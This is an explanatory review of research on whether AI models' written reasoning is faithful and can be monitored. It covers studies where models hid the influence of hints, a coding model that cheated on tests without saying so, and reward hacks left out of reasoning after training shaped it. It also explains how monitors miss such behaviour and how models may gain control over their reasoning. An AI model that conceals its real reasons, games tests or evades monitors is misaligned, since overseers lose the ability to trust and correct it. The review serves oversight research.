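Adding rationales to the training raised average progress on five real tasks from 44.5% to 80.1%, and success in simulation from 16.4% to 38.3%. The real tests had only 52 trials per system, but the simulation had 1,400. The robot wrote nothing in either case, so the whole gain came from how training changed the weights. The model's internal representations of people and robots doing the same kind of task also became more alike. For a given robot frame, the human frame with the most similar representation showed the same skill 76% of the time, up from 51%.

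In simulation, replacing the rationales with a list of the current subtask, object positions and the path ahead lowered success to 5.3%, well below the result with no reasoning text. When movements were written in a numerical code called FAST instead of words, the rationales raised success in simulation by 7.1 points but lowered progress on the real tasks from 35.2% to 26.1%. The rationales may have worked mainly by describing the movement in more words. Training on rationales paired with the wrong scenes would show whether the physical reasons mattered.

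Zha and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning in simulation, rewarding descriptions that matched demonstrated movements. The model had learned from rationales, but its success rose by 19.4 points when it wrote only the descriptions and by 12.7 when it wrote rationales first. They suggest that its rationales were poor because it had never trained on rationales for that robot's data.

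## What an overseer can infer from a trained explanation

EgoLAP's robot writes nothing while it works, but many language agents log their reasoning, and an overseer (a person or another model that checks the agent's work) can read the log. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading it can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone. But an overseer usually can't rerun the agent with its reasoning removed or replaced, so has to judge from the text.

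Suppose a shopping agent writes "the blue shirt is within the budget". The overseer might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that the agent chose the shirt because of its price, that it would choose differently if the price changed, or only that it is about to click the shirt.

### Hints that models leave out

Researchers can test the first conclusion by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. They ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C when it sees the hint, a faithful explanation should mention the professor. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that such cues could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found the same problem in models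 trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites acknowledgement rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint in the Anthropic study.

Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, a leaked answer and an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to. Young searched these responses for words that referred to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked", checking the thinking and the answer shown to the user separately.

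| Where the words appeared | Share of responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4 |
| Thinking only | 55.4 |
| Answer only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 11.8 |

An overseer who reads only the final answer would therefore miss most of the mentions. The share of cases where the words appeared only in the thinking varied widely by model. It was 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, 93.0% for GPT-OSS-120B, 43.7% for QwQ-32B, 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained any of the words. The share also varied by type of hint, from 72.2% when the hint was a supposed earlier answer to 38.7% when it was a professor's opinion.

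These figures don't measure how often the models admitted that the hint had influenced them. A model that writes "the professor suggests C, but I'll check" and then argues for C has used the word "professor" without admitting that the hint influenced it. In an earlier study of the same responses, Young had a language model judge the whole chain of thought. The professor hint was the least faithfully reported in that study, but the most openly mentioned in the word search. Young cautions that the two methods may measure different things. The words can also appear by chance in thousands of tokens of thinking, especially common ones such as "source" and "pattern".

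### Was the hint the cause?

A model may choose the hinted option for its own reasons, in which case there is no influence to report. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, worked out how much this can distort a monitor's score. Let p₁ be the rate at which the model gives the hinted answer with the hint, and p₀ the rate without it. At least a share R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ of the hinted answers occurred because of the hint. If the monitor flags a share d of all the hinted answers, the share c that it catches among those the hint caused must satisfy

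max(0, (d + R − 1) / R) ≤ c ≤ min(1, d / R)

Suppose a model chooses C 40% of the time with the hint and 10% without it, so R is 0.75. If the monitor flags 60% of the C answers, it catches between 47% and 80% of those the hint caused. It catches 80% if every flag falls on an answer the hint caused, and 47% if it also flags every C answer the model would have given anyway.

A common monitorability score uses the upper bound. After one of Fu's training runs, that score rose by 12.45 points on a set of logic questions, but the version based on the lower bound fell by 6.22 points, so it isn't clear that the monitor improved at all. The two bounds are equal when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, so developers can get a firmer result by choosing questions where it almost never does.

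### Faithful but hard to monitor, and the reverse

An explanation's faithfulness depends on what determined the action, but its monitorability depends on who is reading it and what they are looking for. For example, a shopping agent that favours sponsored products might tend to mention "premium fabric" when it clicks one, because sponsors' pages use that phrase. This rationale is unfaithful because the fabric didn't affect the choice, but an overseer who has noticed the pattern can use the phrase to detect the bias.

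*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to the reverse, in which DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. When the researchers removed a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This is modest evidence that the step the model described in its reasoning affected its verdict.

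Three OpenAI models then used the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer to judge whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their majority verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53%. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the majority verdict identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

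In one case, a program reserved space for two copies of a string. DeepSeek-14B wrote that null characters inside the string would make the program underestimate its length, so the copies would overflow the space. But the functions that copy the string stop at the same null character as the function that measures it. All three jurors accepted the argument, and two human reviewers rejected it. If DeepSeek-14B reached its verdict this way, the argument was faithful but still wrong.

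Li and colleagues also studied a hint that appealed to authority. A monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones in a small set of cases, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor may not have needed the reasoning. Seven analyses of the model's internals found no compact mechanism behind the change, which leaves the faithfulness of the reasoning unverified but doesn't show that it was unfaithful.

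### When training shortens the reasoning

The two properties can also respond differently to the same training. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small models to reason more briefly, using three methods. One method takes a length limit in the prompt, and the researchers tested it with three limits, which gives five settings for each model. They measured faithfulness by whether the model's reasoning on one case helped other models predict its answer on a similar case. If the predictors' accuracy is a₀ without the reasoning and a₁ with it, the gain is

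(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

An improvement from 60% to 72% is 0.12 out of a possible 0.40, or a gain of 0.3. This gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, mainly because the models had become less consistent. If a model gives its most common answer only 60% of the time, no explanation can help a reader predict its answer correctly more often than that.

One task was to predict diabetes from patient records. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the others, and it gave glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training, in one of the five settings, it answered "yes" in 91% of samples for the diabetic range, about half for the prediabetic range and a quarter for normal glucose. It still gave glucose as the main factor, but the gain in predicting its answers from reading its reasoning had fallen from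 76.7% to 11.8%. Glucose may still have been the largest influence on the answers, but knowing this no longer let a reader predict them reliably.

Even the original models' reasoning was a poor guide to what would change their answers. When the second answer differed from the first, reading the reasoning made the predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate. Olmo3-7B dismissed one patient's genetic risk as unimportant, then changed its answer for a patient who differed only in genetic risk. An overseer who reads "I chose the blue shirt for its price" should be similarly careful about predicting what the agent would do at another price.

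Monitorability usually fell only slightly. When the researchers added information about what a user wanted to hear, a monitor could still detect from the reasoning when this had changed the answer. No model's score fell by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, though some models wrote 70% less. On medical questions with misleading cues, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a certain answer, most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. Under the tightest length limit, every model's score fell by more than 0.2.

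Qwen3-4B's reasoning on the medical questions got worse in a way that matters for trained rationales. Among the responses that gave the cued answer, the share that mentioned the cue only as confirmation of a clinical argument rose from 11% to 37% under the tightest limit. One chain included "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". The cue is visible, but a reader would think the model had reached the answer independently.

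### Training for monitorability

Developers could also train for monitorability directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for making the model's own output easier to predict. They sample n chains and outputs for the same prompt x. The reward for chain zᵢ and output oᵢ is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

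where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose a shopping agent writes four chains. After two of them it would click the blue shirt with probability 0.9, and after the other two with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.5. If a one-token output "blue" follows one of the first two, the reward is ln(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability were 0.5 after every chain, the reward would be zero, because the chain would tell a reader nothing about the click. LeAct uses a similar ratio, but it measures how well a rationale predicts the expert's action. Here a chain that reliably leads to a bad action can score as highly as one that leads to a good action.

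The training concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, to discourage it from inventing a private code.

In one test, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly, which lowered a language-model judge's ratings of how complete and readable its reasoning was. The new training recovered 56.3% of that loss on science questions while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. In another test, a coding model had learned to cheat on its tests without mentioning it. The new training cut its cheating rate from 86.3% to 26.6%. A monitor then caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4% before the training, and wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest solutions.

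The method also helped models whose reasoning had not been degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor tried to predict from partial reasoning whether the response would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. There was less evidence that the method increased the reasoning's effect on the answer. On a set of ethical judgments, the share of reasoning chains with at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer rose from 15% to 18%, well within the margin of error, while the chains nearly doubled in length.

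Anwar and colleagues set three requirements for training that aims to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. It should improve even the least monitorable reasoning, preserve the model's useful abilities, and not make the model better at manipulating its reasoning to evade a monitor. They build the first two into the objective but say no training objective can guarantee the third. Their method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it at least doesn't train the model to fool a particular monitor.

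The reward also concerns only what the model will do, not why. "I will click the blue shirt" makes the click perfectly predictable without explaining it. Fu and colleagues raise the related objection that the reward can favour information unrelated to what the monitor is looking for.

Fu and colleagues' own methods target particular influences. In one, a copy of the model is guided to describe how it used or rejected a piece of added information, and the model then trains on that text without the guidance. Another uses rewards based on a monitor's judgments, and the third uses a teacher's feedback on text the model writes itself. All three generally improved monitorability by both of Fu's measures. An agent trained this way might more readily disclose the influence of a sponsored label, but it could learn to mention labels that didn't affect it. Fu and colleagues therefore also count how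 often the monitor wrongly reports an influence.

### Monitorability as models improve

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how ordinary training affects two proxies for monitorability. The first is how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning. This ability improves when the base model predicts text better and when its architecture changes in certain ways. The second is how well the model can control what its reasoning looks like, which reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

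The evidence on agents' control over their own reasoning is mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that this control falls quickly with more post-training, the stage after a model learns to predict general text. The effect probably depends on what that stage contains. Rationales are usually model-generated data, so training on them might make it easier for an agent to control its reasoning, but OpenAI's summary doesn't address rationales specifically. Britain's AI Security Institute has also found signs of decline in its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

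### Does training on justifications teach justification?

Early experience trains an agent on rationales that nearly always support the action that follows. From thousands of such examples, the agent could learn what good reasons look like, but it could also learn to argue for whatever it is about to do. When the agent acts by itself, its prompt contains no expert action, so an agent with this habit would argue for the action it was already inclined to take, such as clicking on a red shirt.

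An agent's rationales would tell an overseer little about whether its actions were right if it wrote convincing ones almost as often before mistakes as before correct actions. Suppose the agent clicks correctly 80% of the time, and writes a convincing rationale before 95% of its correct clicks and 90% of its mistakes. Reading a convincing rationale should then raise the overseer's confidence that the click is correct from 80% to 81%. If the agent wrote convincing rationales before only 30% of its mistakes, that confidence should rise to 93%.

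The reply is that a grounded comparison also gives reasons against the agent's own proposals, based on what happened when it tried them. To write one, the agent has to predict where each click would lead, and it is hard to argue for a $30 shirt on a $20 budget after writing down the price. The agent writes the rationale before it clicks, so the prediction can still change its choice. If it defends the shirt anyway, it has to leave out the price or get it wrong, and an overseer can check for either by comparing the rationale with the page.

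Both arguments have gaps. The examples justify the expert's action over the agent's own inclinations, so they don't literally teach the agent to defend those inclinations. The worry applies if the agent chooses an action before writing its explanation, which seems most likely for easy or familiar choices. The reply depends on the rationales being grounded, but the published ScienceWorld example goes from doubt about an action to full support for it without any new evidence. The reply also depends on agents learning to predict consequences, but Che and colleagues found that an agent can improve nearly as much from training on the wrong consequences.

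The worry seems stronger for rationales written without outcomes, as in STaR, because nothing limits what the model can claim in support of the answer. It is weaker for ACT, where the model reasons before it knows which action will earn the reward, though the reward isn't based on its reasons.

Some indirect evidence comes from training that directly shaped models' reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run of this kind. The share of reward hacks (ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly) that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant. OpenAI accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training and concluded that this was unlikely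 to have had substantial effects on monitorability. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Shaping the reasoning can therefore make it a less accurate account of what the model does, but it doesn't always. Both cases involved rewards, and training a model to copy fixed rationales may have a different effect.

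The results from early experience, ACT and LeAct don't settle which of the two arguments is right. To test them, developers could train two copies of a model on the same states, expert actions and alternatives. One copy would learn from rationales written without any outcomes, and the other from comparisons of similar length based on the real outcomes. The developers would then start each agent's response with "I'll click the red shirt because" and let it finish the rationale and choose any action. An agent that had learned to justify would praise the colour and click red, while one that had learned to check would write that the red shirt is over the budget and click blue.

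The developers should swap the prices in half the cases, so that an agent can't do well just by rejecting whatever the opening words recommend. They should also include some products whose price appears only after a click. An agent that checks consequences should click to see the price before buying. If one copy corrected itself in 50% of cases and the other in 60%, testing each on about 390 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

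An overseer could then read the rationales without seeing the results of the clicks, and try to tell the correct clicks from the mistakes. This matters because an agent might correct itself more often but still write equally convincing rationales for its remaining mistakes.
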